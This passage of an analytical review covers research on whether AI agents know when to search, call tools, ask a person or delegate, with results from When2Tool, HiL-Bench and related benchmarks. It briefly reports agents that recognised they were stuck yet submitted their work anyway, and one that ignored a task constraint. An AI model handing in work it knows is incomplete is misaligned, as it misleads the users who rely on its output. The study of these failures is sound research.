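The researchers did not report training an agent on this task by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and the behaviour that earns more reward is strengthened. Such training might teach an agent when to retrieve without a supplied estimate of what it knows. *AdaSearch* (2025) found that Search-R1, an agent trained this way, searched on every question, including those it could answer from memory. This is only weak evidence that such training would fail here, because Search-R1 was rewarded only for right answers and not for avoiding unnecessary searches.

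### Boxes and file formats

The other two tasks test whether an agent can use an estimate about the world. In the Pandora's Box task, based on a 1979 problem by the economist Martin Weitzman, one of several boxes holds a prize. The agent can either open a box to check it, which discounts the reward, or guess which box holds the prize.

With two boxes, let *q* be the chance that the likelier box holds the prize. If the agent names that box immediately, it earns *q* on average. If it checks the box first, it learns where the prize is whatever the result, so it is certain to earn the discount factor. It should name the box immediately if *q* is at least as large as the discount factor and check otherwise. If *q* is 0.7, the agent should check at a discount factor of 0.8 and name the box immediately at 0.5.

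Ding and colleagues ran 100 games with three boxes, where a failed check may still leave the agent unsure. With the odds in its prompt, the agent followed the best policy in 94% of games and earned an average reward of 0.625, close to the best possible 0.649. Without the odds, it followed that policy in 23% of games and earned 0.476, since reasoning can't recover odds the agent hasn't seen. The agent also needed to reason about the odds. When it had them but reasoning was turned off, it followed the best policy in only 20% of games and earned 0.436. In one of these games, box B had a 68% chance of holding the prize, and each check multiplied the reward by a discount factor of 0.2. The agent checked the box with a 4% chance, then checked B, then named the third box. It was right, but the two checks had cut its reward to 0.04. Naming B at the start would have earned 0.68 on average.

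In the file-reading task, the agent answers a question about a data file whose format it doesn't know. The file may separate its columns with commas, semicolons or tabs, use either of two quotation marks, and start with a row that the agent should skip. The agent can run a test that reveals one of these features, or run code based on a guess, but either action reduces its reward. File names contain hints, such as "tsv" for tabs. The researchers trained a small separate model on 1,400 example tasks to turn these hints into probabilities, which they put in the agent's prompt.

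| | Reward without the estimate | Reward with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.229 | 0.240 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.259 | 0.268 |

All four agents answered at least 94% of the questions correctly, so they differed mainly in the penalties they incurred for tests and code attempts. The agent trained by reinforcement learning without the estimate always ran a test before its first attempt at code, however heavily each action was penalized. Its training examples contained the link between names and formats, but it did not learn to use it. With the estimate, the trained agent sometimes tried code first.

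The estimate raised the trained agent's reward by 0.022 when the penalty for running code was half the penalty for running a test, and by 0.012 when the two penalties were equal. It made no significant difference when the penalty for running code was two or four times the penalty for a test.

A fixed policy of always trying code first, using the predicted formats, also performed well. Its average reward, calculated from the reported differences, was about 0.25, compared with 0.240 for the prompted agent that had the same predictions and could reason about them. The trained agent with the estimate did significantly better than this policy only when the penalty for running code was highest. A harness with a simple rule could therefore get much of the estimate's benefit.

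### Worse estimates

In an appendix, Ding and colleagues replaced the format predictions with worse ones for the trained agent.

| Estimate | Formats predicted correctly | Reward | Code runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from file names | 67% | 0.269 | 1.46 |
| Same, with 40% of predictions swapped | 52% | 0.251 | 1.71 |
| Equal odds for every format | 46% | 0.251 | 1.53 |
| Deliberately wrong, at 95% confidence | 33% | 0.203 | 2.26 |

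The paper describes this decline as gradual and concludes that rough estimates are good enough. The first row supports that conclusion, since a predictor that was wrong a third of the time still helped. But the agents in the second and third rows earned slightly less than the agent trained without an estimate, which earned 0.259, so an estimate has to be reasonably accurate before it helps.

Confident errors did by far the most damage. Even then, the agent answered 94.4% of the questions correctly, because it could tell from failed code that something was wrong, and most of the loss came from the extra attempts. An agent that is overconfident about its own memory may get no such warning. For example, if it answers a PopQA question directly, the task ends even if the answer is wrong.

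### Whose knowledge was it?

Only the question-answering task concerns self-knowledge, so the evidence that an agent benefits from knowing its own limits is the gain of 0.010 on PopQA. The box odds describe where a prize is, and the format probabilities describe files. The larger effects on those tasks show that a reasoning model can use probabilities when it has them.

Even on PopQA, the agent did not have an accurate estimate of its own. The researchers fitted the correction outside the model, using questions with known answers. The experiment therefore shows that an accurate estimate is valuable to an agent, but not that agents already have one. The model did rank the questions by confidence, and the harness turned that ranking into usable probabilities.

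Correcting a model's confidence estimates matters even when a harness also makes the decision, as *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) inadvertently shows. Ten models took questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, and were allowed to abstain. When the penalty for a wrong answer was at least ten times the reward for a right one, the models still answered almost every question. The researchers then applied the threshold rule for the models, using their uncorrected confidence. Every model's score improved, with GPT-5-mini's rising from −0.537 to −0.087 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten still scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question, because the rule was correct but the confidence it used was far too high.

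### Who should apply the rule

Ding and colleagues report how often the agent's choices matched the retrieval rule, but not what a harness would have scored by applying the rule itself. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for a similar choice. Eight models could answer trivia questions alone or give up points to use a larger model's answer. Both answers to each question were fixed in advance, and a right answer was worth one point. A simple program that chose the option with the higher expected score scored 0.180 to 0.273 points more per question than the models did with their own choices.

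The program needed hardly any self-knowledge, since it did equally well or slightly better when You and colleagues replaced its confidence estimate for each question with a single average accuracy for each model. This casts some doubt on the claim that agents need to know what they know. Part of the explanation may be the deduction for buying an answer, which went up to 1.5 points. At that level, buying an answer loses points on every question, so telling the questions apart doesn't help. The discounts on PopQA covered a range where the best choice varied more from question to question. One of the eight models also had the same corrected confidence for every question, so its estimates could not have done better than an average.

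On their own, the models failed to weigh their confidence against the points they lost by asking for help. In a separate multiple-choice experiment, all seven models tested sometimes asked an expert for help even when a correct answer from the expert scored less than a wrong answer of their own. They did ask more often when their confidence was low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) likewise reports that stated confidence predicted when each of four models would abstain.

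Giving models the figures did not fix this. When You and colleagues put the expected scores in the prompts of three models, the models' unaided accuracy fell by between 5.6 and 35.6 percentage points in one version of the test, and their scores mostly fell too. This may not contradict Calibrate-Then-Act, because these models ran with reasoning off, and Ding and colleagues' agent also failed to use the box odds without reasoning. An agent that can reason may use a supplied estimate well. If the harness applies the rule itself, the agent doesn't have to use the estimate, and the prompt for answering stays unchanged.

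Either way, someone has to choose the right quantities to estimate. The rule on PopQA treats retrieval as equally useful for every question, but *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in how much web search helps. When GPT-OSS-120B described people and things, web search improved 44% of the descriptions that were poor or middling without it and made 32% of the good ones worse. The researchers could predict from a model's internal state whether it needed help, but they couldn't reliably predict whether a search would help.

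Differences in cost complicate the choice further. Suppose one tool adds 0.6 to the expected value of a task and costs 0.9, while another adds 0.4 and costs 0.3. Only the second is worth acquiring, although the first adds more value. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Scores Are Not Decisions* that an agent can stop acquiring tools at the wrong point even with a perfectly calibrated estimate of whether it already has enough, because the decision depends on how much further tools would add relative to their cost. They trained a small program to make that comparison before the agent starts work. On customer-service tasks, the program reduced the number of information-gathering tools offered to the agent from 7 to an average of 4.4, and the agent's success rate stayed about the same.

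## Recognising when a tool is needed: When2Tool

In Calibrate-Then-Act, the harness corrected the agent's confidence before the agent decided whether to search. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* that the model contains a usable signal of whether a tool is needed before it writes a word, and that agents waste tool calls because they don't act on this signal. They built a benchmark, When2Tool, to measure the waste and a method, Probe&Prefill, to reduce it.

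An agent can overuse tools by calling one for something the model would have got right alone, or underuse them by answering alone when the model needed one. Overuse adds fees and delay and sometimes introduces errors.

### Computing, knowing and executing

When2Tool has 18 environments, each a family of tasks with tools that can solve them. They cover three things a model has to assess about itself: whether it can compute the answer, whether it already knows the answer, and whether it can execute the task reliably. Six environments cover each of these. Five have single problems, and the sixth chains three problems so that each answer feeds into the next problem.

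The computing environments cover arithmetic, statistics, combinations, matrices and prime numbers. The knowledge environments cover general facts, historical dates, game rules, hashes and ciphers. In the execution environments, the model has all the information it needs but must follow a procedure without making mistakes, for example when editing lists, counting days, running code, scheduling meetings or matching text patterns.

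| Question | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I compute this? | 20 + 20 | (810 × 87) − 85 + 178 | A product of an 11-digit and a 12-digit number, minus a 9-digit number |
| Do I know this? | Year of the first Moon landing | Year of the Treaty of Tordesillas | Year of the "Accord of Velmorath", an invented event |
| Can I execute this reliably? | Output of code that counts the letters in "hello" | Output of code that sums the squares of 1 to 5 | Output of a loop that runs for 111 steps |

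Sun and colleagues tested six open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Without tools, they solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. The smallest model solved only 37% of the easy tasks, so a weak model can need a tool even for an easy task.

### Too many calls, then too few

With no instructions about when to use tools, the models made about 2,100 to 4,400 tool calls on the 2,250 single-problem test tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks, although it could solve about three-quarters of easy tasks without tools.

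Telling the models to use tools only if necessary barely changed this. Telling them that tools were expensive cut 0.46 calls per task on average, but accuracy fell by 8.4 percentage points. The cuts were somewhat selective, with 0.55 fewer calls per easy task and 0.35 fewer per hard task. But the models still dropped many calls they needed, and accuracy on hard tasks fell by 11.1 points. The effect varied between models. Qwen3-32B made 20% fewer calls and lost less than one point of accuracy, while Qwen3-14B lost about 16.

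The researchers also had the models reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. This cut Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 83.1% to 47.9% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 79.5% to 31.2%. These drops are weak evidence about the models' judgment, because the Llama models wrote that they would call a tool and then never produced a valid call. Qwen3-14B could still call tools after reasoning. It made 28% fewer calls, and its accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

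### Reading the need for a tool

To train a probe, Sun and colleagues first made each model attempt 900 training tasks without tools. They labelled a task 0 if the model solved it and 1 if it failed, so the same task could have different labels for different models. They then ran each prompt through the model and recorded its activations at the last token, just before it would start to write. They joined the activations from all layers into one long list of numbers, *x*, and fitted a logistic regression:

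p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the model needs a tool, *w* holds one weight for each activation, and *b* is a constant. On the test tasks, the probes had an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. With only 90 training tasks, every probe scored above 0.81. Reading the probe takes less than a millisecond because the model already computes these activations.

Probe&Prefill uses the reading to write the opening of the model's reply. If *p* is below a threshold, the harness inserts "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it inserts "I need to use a tool for this question." The model usually acts on the inserted sentence, but it can still do the opposite. A stricter version forces the reply into the format of a direct answer or a tool call. Raising the threshold makes the agent skip more tool calls.

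With the threshold at 0.5, the models made 38% fewer calls on average and lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy.

| Model | AUROC of probe | Accuracy, default | Accuracy, Probe&Prefill | Calls, default | Calls, Probe&Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 88.2% | 88.3% | 2,709 | 2,128 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | 89.2% | 88.5% | 2,118 | 1,309 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | 93.7% | 92.4% | 2,211 | 1,227 |
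| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 | 94.1% | 90.1% | 2,404 | 1,155 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 79.5% | 69.7% | 3,708 | 2,381 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 83.1% | 88.3% | 4,377 | 2,871 |

The average loss is small partly because Llama-3.3-70B gained five points, while the other five models lost 3.1 points on average. The probe's choices probably don't explain Llama's gain, since the inserted sentence had little effect on that model's behaviour and its accuracy hardly changed with the threshold. A more cautious threshold can avoid the loss. At 0.3, Qwen3-14B made 32% fewer calls and its accuracy rose slightly, to 94.1%.

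The savings were also selective. On average, the models dropped 0.66 calls per easy task and 0.24 per hard task.

A harness without access to activations could ask the model whether it can solve the task without tools and insert the same sentences based on its answer. When Sun and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B, accuracy was 87.1% at about 0.76 calls per task, compared with 90.4% for the probe at the same number of calls. Unlike the simple question, the probe had been trained on 900 labelled tasks.

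### Fewer searches on real questions

Sun and colleagues also tried the method with Qwen3-4B on six question-answering datasets used to evaluate Search-o1, a framework for agents that search while they reason. Searches fell most on 2WikiMultihopQA, by 56%, while accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.2%, or seven more correct answers out of 250.

A plain instruction saved nearly as many searches. When the prompt said that tool use was mandatory, the agent made 53% fewer searches than by default and answered 36.0% of questions correctly. By default it had searched 2.7 times per question, so it may have cut most of the extra searches by searching once instead of repeatedly, which requires no knowledge of its own limits. On another dataset, MuSiQue, the instruction saved more searches than the probe at the same accuracy. The researchers also used the test questions to choose the probe's best threshold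 for each dataset, which makes its reported results look better.

### Self-knowledge or task difficulty?

As in the contract experiment, a probe may predict well by detecting only how hard a task is for language models in general. Multiplying 12-digit numbers is hard for any language model, and no model was trained on text about the Accord of Velmorath, so a probe that detected large numbers and unfamiliar names would often be right.

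To check this, Sun and colleagues trained a second probe to separate easy tasks from hard ones, regardless of how the model had done on them. At about 0.46 calls per task, Qwen3-4B got 84.8% right with the original probe and 82.2% with the difficulty probe. Labels based on the model's own results therefore seem to help a little, but the difficulty probe was also trained on fewer tasks, with no medium ones. The researchers acknowledge that the original probe may still rely on surface signs of difficulty.

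A better test is whether another model's activations predict the same failures. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of a different model given the same question. If both probes do equally well, the useful information is probably in the question.

Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that detected one model's self-knowledge would also predict the other model's results quite well. To correct for this, Ashuach and colleagues scored the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations then had an advantage of about 5% over the other model's on factual questions and none in mathematics.

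If this pattern holds for When2Tool, the probe may detect some self-knowledge on factual questions, but mostly difficulty on calculations. Sun and colleagues did not make this comparison.

Two other studies give reason for caution. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) found that a model's own activations, read before it solved any questions, were no better than other models' activations at revealing which kinds of visual task it was weak at. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten simple features of a written answer predicted its correctness at least as well as probes did. That study examined finished answers, whereas the When2Tool probe reads the model before it answers, so a useful check would be to compare the probe with a similar baseline that uses only the text of the task.

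The distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants to spend less on tool calls, since an accurate difficulty rating also reduces them. But if difficulty is enough to decide when a tool is needed, a separate program could rate each task from its text, and the harness would not need access to the model's activations. The claim that agents "already know" when to call tools would then be too strong.

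### The knowing-doing gap

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) also defined the need for a tool separately for each model, but more strictly. They counted a tool as necessary for a question unless the model answered correctly in all ten attempts without tools. They then gave four models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions from TruthfulQA, and compared when each model called a tool with when it needed one.

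| Model | Arithmetic: needless calls | Arithmetic: missed calls | TruthfulQA: needless calls | TruthfulQA: missed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 12.7% | 20.1% |

The models' choices failed to match their needs on 26.5% to 54.0% of all arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of all factual questions. Qwen3-8B overused the calculator but underused search, so a general instruction to call tools more or less often would help on one set and hurt on the other. The strict definition of need raises the measured rate of underuse, because a model that is right nine times out of ten still counts as needing a tool.

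Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a tool was needed and another to predict whether the model would call one. Both often worked, though need was harder to predict on TruthfulQA. In most cases where need and action differed, the probe for need was right and the model's action was wrong. The researchers call this a knowing-doing gap. Agents that recognise a blocked task but carry on with it show something similar.

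The two probes also used almost unrelated combinations of activations near the model's output, which suggests that the signal that a tool is needed has little influence on the decision to call one. This is only suggestive, because two probes can make similar predictions from different weights when many activations carry overlapping information. The probe for need was also trained on the correct labels, so it could be more accurate than the model's actions even if the model never used that information as a belief about itself.

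A harness could still use this information. When Cheng and colleagues forced or blocked calls according to the probe, the rate of mismatch between Qwen3-8B's tool calls and its need for them fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on new arithmetic problems and from 30.5% to 19.9% on TruthfulQA. They did not report how many more answers were right.

Asking the models whether they needed a tool worked badly. Their yes-or-no answers had a correlation with actual need of between −0.04 and 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama-3.1-8B answered that it needed no tool for any TruthfulQA question, and then made no calls. Asking therefore brought the models' actions closer to their answers, but the answers were often wrong.

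### Saving calls and improving answers

*Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already used a probe to improve decisions about tools. In its method, MeCo, the model says whether it needs a tool, and a probe reading its activations at that first "yes" or "no" helps decide whether to trust the answer. On a set of questions about whether a tool was needed, MeCo raised Llama-3-8B's share of correct decisions from 58.3% to 74.0%. After the researchers trained the model on 4,000 examples of tool use, it was right 80.8% of the time without MeCo, and MeCo added only 1.5 points. They did not test whether the better decisions led to more completed tasks.

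In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained five models on worked solutions in which each step used either the model's own knowledge or a tool, with a written reason for the choice. They report 24% fewer tool calls and 37% higher performance on average, but the two gains came largely from different kinds of task.

| Task | Change in calls per question | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
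| Mathematics | −3.30 to −0.76 | −6.3 to +5.5 points of accuracy |
| Current facts | −1.07 to −0.19 | +3 to +15 points of accuracy |
| Working out what a user wants | −0.20 to +1.54 | +22 to +35 points of missing details recovered |

In mathematics, the models made far fewer tool calls and accuracy changed little. The largest improvements came from asking users for missing details, where four of the five models made more calls than before. Questions about current facts were the only kind on which every model made fewer calls and gave better answers. A separate model, GPT-4o, helped decide which training steps needed tools, so the training may have taught the models general rules, such as looking up recent facts, more than it taught them about their own limits.

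Sun and colleagues found a similar split when they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on their 900 training tasks. Its accuracy rose from 89.2% to 91.3%, but it made as many calls as before. At the 0.5 threshold, the probe cut calls without improving accuracy. Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on the price of a call. Ding and colleagues' retrieval rule accounts for that price, but a fixed threshold does not.

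Models that make fewer needless tool calls don't necessarily do better work. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a self-awareness score out of 100, based on whether they could name the tools a task needed and whether they used those tools when working freely. Models with higher scores tended to do better on tasks that required tools. On the 398 tasks that the researchers judged to need no tools, the pattern was closer to the reverse. Seven models passed about 60% of these tasks, and all of them scored above 31. Of the eleven models that passed more than 80%, ten scored below 29. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that restraint caused failures. The researchers also used the same judgement of which tasks needed tools for every model, so some calls counted as needless may have helped.

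The same study found that models with higher self-awareness scores made fewer calls on these tasks, with a correlation of −0.75. But any call on a task labelled as needing no tool lowers the score, so part of that relationship follows from how the researchers defined the score.

Better choices about when to search could still improve answers considerably. Wu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5's scores for describing people and things under different search policies. It scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.85 when it decided for itself and searched for 32% of the items. It would have scored 0.94 if it had searched only where the results showed that searching helped, which was 39% of the items. No real agent could reliably match that policy, because it uses hindsight. But it needs only slightly more searches than GPT-5.5 made, so most of the possible gain came from choosing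 different items to search for.

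## Asking a person for missing information: HiL-Bench

A search engine can't find a fact that exists only in someone's head. If a user asks an agent to count the "quick pit stops" in a racing database and nobody has written down how many seconds counts as quick, the agent has to ask or guess. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki et al., 2026) tested whether agents notice such gaps and ask about them.

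### Planting the gaps

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks. Half come from SWE-Bench Pro, where agents resolve issues in large code repositories, and half from BIRD, where they answer questions by writing SQL database queries. Annotators edited each task to contain three to five gaps, 1,131 in all. Of these, 42% are missing values, such as the pit-stop threshold. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for "countries in the Middle East", which different users would define differently. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones.

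The annotators rejected any gap that an agent could fill by guessing or searching the files. A common default such as three retries didn't qualify, because an experienced developer would guess it. The researchers then dropped tasks that models solved more than 5% of the time without asking, and kept only those that at least one model could usually solve when given all the missing information. Every gap has a stored answer, so the benchmark leaves out tasks that no answer can unblock.

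Most gaps become visible only after work has started. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. An agent therefore can't do well by asking all its questions at the start.

The agent asks questions through a tool, and another model, Llama-3.3-70B, answers in place of a person. If a question targets a planted gap, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Vague questions get no answer, and a question that covers several gaps gets an answer to only one. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, every agent is told in its prompt that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve from its surroundings.

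### Scoring the questions

Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions on two measures. Precision is the share of its questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that it resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the paper's example, an agent faces five gaps and resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or about 14.5%. If it had resolved the same four gaps with five questions, its precision and Ask-F1 would both have been 80%.

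A high Ask-F1 doesn't guarantee a finished task. An agent that asks four perfect questions about four of five gaps scores 89% but still fails, because the task needs all five answers. But an agent can pass with a score of 18% if it resolves all five gaps by asking 50 questions. Ask-F1 also doesn't account for the value of the person's time or the damage a wrong guess would do.

### How much the agents lost

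In the table below, a model passes a task if it solves it in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Passed, full information | Passed, must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
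| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
| **Coding tasks** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |

Every model's pass rate fell by more than 50 points when it had to ask a person for missing information. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result, on database tasks, where its pass rate fell from 90.7% to 39.3%.

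The drop is so large partly because missed gaps compound. Suppose an agent has a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, independently of the others. It finds all four in about 14% of attempts (0.61^4), and in at least one of three attempts about 36% of the time. That is close to Opus 4.6's pass rate, and the same calculation gives about 33% for Gemini, which passed 35.3%. With 90% recall, the agent would find all four in at least one of three attempts 96% of the time, so a moderate improvement in noticing gaps would help a lot on these tasks.

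Newer models do much better. On the leaderboard in December 2026, Muse Wonder scores 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3, apparently as percentages of all tasks passed in at least one of three attempts. Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 there, well above the 24% in the paper's appendix, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. But the top score is about twice that of Opus 4.6, and the paper's finding that frontier models recover only a fraction of their full-information performance is out of date. Scale Labs doesn't list full-information scores for the new models, so it isn't clear how much they still lose by having to ask.

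### How the models failed

Trinh and colleagues used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to sort more than 3,600 failures by type. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that anything was missing. GPT-5.4, asked to find mentorship badges, dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another run, it used a database column listed as nonexistent in its instructions. These models asked fewer than two questions per task, so having someone to ask made little difference.

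Gemini asked the most questions on database tasks, but almost two-thirds were irrelevant. The tool still reduced the number of database failures in which Gemini never took the critical step, such as running its query. The sorting model found 28 of these failures without the tool and 3 with it. On coding tasks, however, Gemini's failures to finish became more common with the tool.

Claude explored at length, using up to five times as many tokens as the other models, often without taking the decisive step. Trinh and colleagues describe this pattern as detecting uncertainty without acting on it, much like the knowing-doing gap that Cheng and colleagues found with tools. Their main evidence is that in 9 of 20 runs (45%) with one class of failure on database tasks, Claude recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Those runs all came from the condition in which it had nobody to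 ask. When it had the tool for asking, the count was 8 of 20, which is still weak evidence for a trait of a whole model family.

### Training and instructing agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, to ask better questions. They trained it on 120 tasks of one kind, either database or coding, and tested it on 30 other tasks of each kind. The model earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also earned a bonus equal to the share of gaps it had found. For example, if it found all four gaps in a task and asked two irrelevant questions, it earned 4 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 1 = 2.0. The reward did not depend on whether the model completed the task.

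A version of the paper by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, also titled *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, gives the gains:

| Test tasks | Ask-F1, untrained | Ask-F1, trained on the other kind | Ask-F1, trained on the same kind | Passed, untrained | Passed, trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | 30% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
| Coding | 4% | 12% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

The test was small, so the higher pass rates amount to about four more database tasks and two more coding tasks out of 30. Still, pass rates rose even though the researchers rewarded only the questions. This is good evidence that asking more of the right questions helped.

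The researchers conclude from the transfer between domains that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve, rather than rules for one kind of task. A simpler explanation is that it became more willing to ask about anything unclear. The reward encourages this. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final bonus, for a total of 0.55, while a miss loses 0.1. A question is therefore worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. Every training task also contained gaps, so the model was never trained on a case where it should ask nothing. Giving the trained agent tasks with no gaps and counting its questions would help separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

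Instructions can also make agents ask more. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., 2026) tested agents in commercial harnesses on HiL-Bench tasks. Some of these harnesses discourage or block questions once the agent has started to write code. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, averaged 0.5 questions by default and passed 7% of tasks. When the researchers gave it a custom tool for asking and told it that it had to ask or it would fail, it averaged 4.7 questions and passed 53%.

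Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, improved only from 3% to 15% with the best instructions the researchers found. Telling it to ask had a modest effect. When it didn't ask, it was usually because it had inferred the answer from existing code, and a rule against doing that worked better.

GPT-5.5 thus looked poor or fairly good at judging when to ask, depending on the harness. But a strong instruction to ask is almost bound to help when every task has at least three gaps. On tasks with no missing information, the same instruction could waste people's time, just as always searching lowered the reward in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

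### What the drop can show

The researchers removed tasks that models could solve without asking, so the drop in pass rates is an upper bound on what better asking would add in ordinary work. If only one task in ten had gaps like these, better asking could raise Opus 4.6's overall pass rate on database work by at most about 5 points, not 51. The annotators also excluded gaps that an experienced worker would fill by guessing correctly, and many real gaps are of this kind.

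Some of the drop on HiL-Bench's coding tasks might remain even if agents asked perfect questions at the right times. An agent that asks has to fit each answer into work it has already begun, while an agent with full information has everything at the start. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tests something similar, with a simulated user who reveals the requirements of a coding task gradually and criticises the work. It reports that agents often recovered most of what the user wanted but still introduced bugs, forgot requirements and struggled to keep their code correct as feedback built up.

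The bigger problem for the claim about self-knowledge is that the task lacks information, not that the agent lacks ability. Nobody can count quick pit stops without the threshold for "quick", however good they are at SQL. To notice that the threshold is missing, an agent has to keep track of what it has been told, but it doesn't need to know how likely it is to write a correct query. It could ask excellent questions even if it badly overestimated its programming skill.

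### Passing a question to a teammate

Self-knowledge matters more when the agent has all the information and must decide whether someone else would do better. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested this with the Delegate Game, which is based on experiments that let animals skip a trial when unsure. Each model first answered a set of questions alone. It then saw a simulated teammate's results on 50 other questions, which showed how good the teammate was. Finally, it went through its own questions again and either answered each one or passed it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct team answers as possible. The model never had to state its confidence.

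If a model is right on a share *a* of the questions and its teammate on a share *t*, a model that knew exactly which questions it would get right would achieve a team accuracy of

a + (1 − a) × t

as long as the two make mistakes independently. If each is right half the time, that is 75%, compared with 50% for either alone.

Ackerman tested 17 models on science questions from GPQA and factual questions from SimpleQA, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. Ackerman then measured how closely a model's decision to answer correlated with whether it had been right when working alone, after controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as the question's topic and length. The highest correlation was 0.3. The decisions correlated more closely with the models' own uncertainty, measured by how evenly a model had spread its probabilities over the possible answers. This correlation reached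 nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better on both measures.

This is better evidence of self-knowledge than the When2Tool probe, because Ackerman controlled for several signs that a question is hard for everyone. It also shows models acting on that knowledge without being asked about it, but acting on it barely improved their results. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 beat the better of the two players working alone, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most cases the team scored well below the better player. A harness that compared the two players' records and sent every question to the stronger one would have beaten nearly all the models' own choices.

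The models look better against an easier standard, their own accuracy when working alone. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same game, made this comparison and found that 8 of 11 models improved on GPQA and 2 on SimpleQA.

Some of the poor results came from a general bias towards answering or delegating. OpenAI's models almost always answered too many questions themselves, while Grok 3 delegated too many. Models also misread signs of difficulty. Several were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may delegate better.

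### A robot that asks when two options remain

In KnowNo, an earlier system for robots that plan with a language model, the harness decides when to ask a person for help (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023, *Robots That Ask For Help*). For example, if someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, the robot should ask which one. The model proposes four possible next steps, the harness adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. The harness keeps every option whose probability is above a cut-off. If exactly one remains, the robot acts. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

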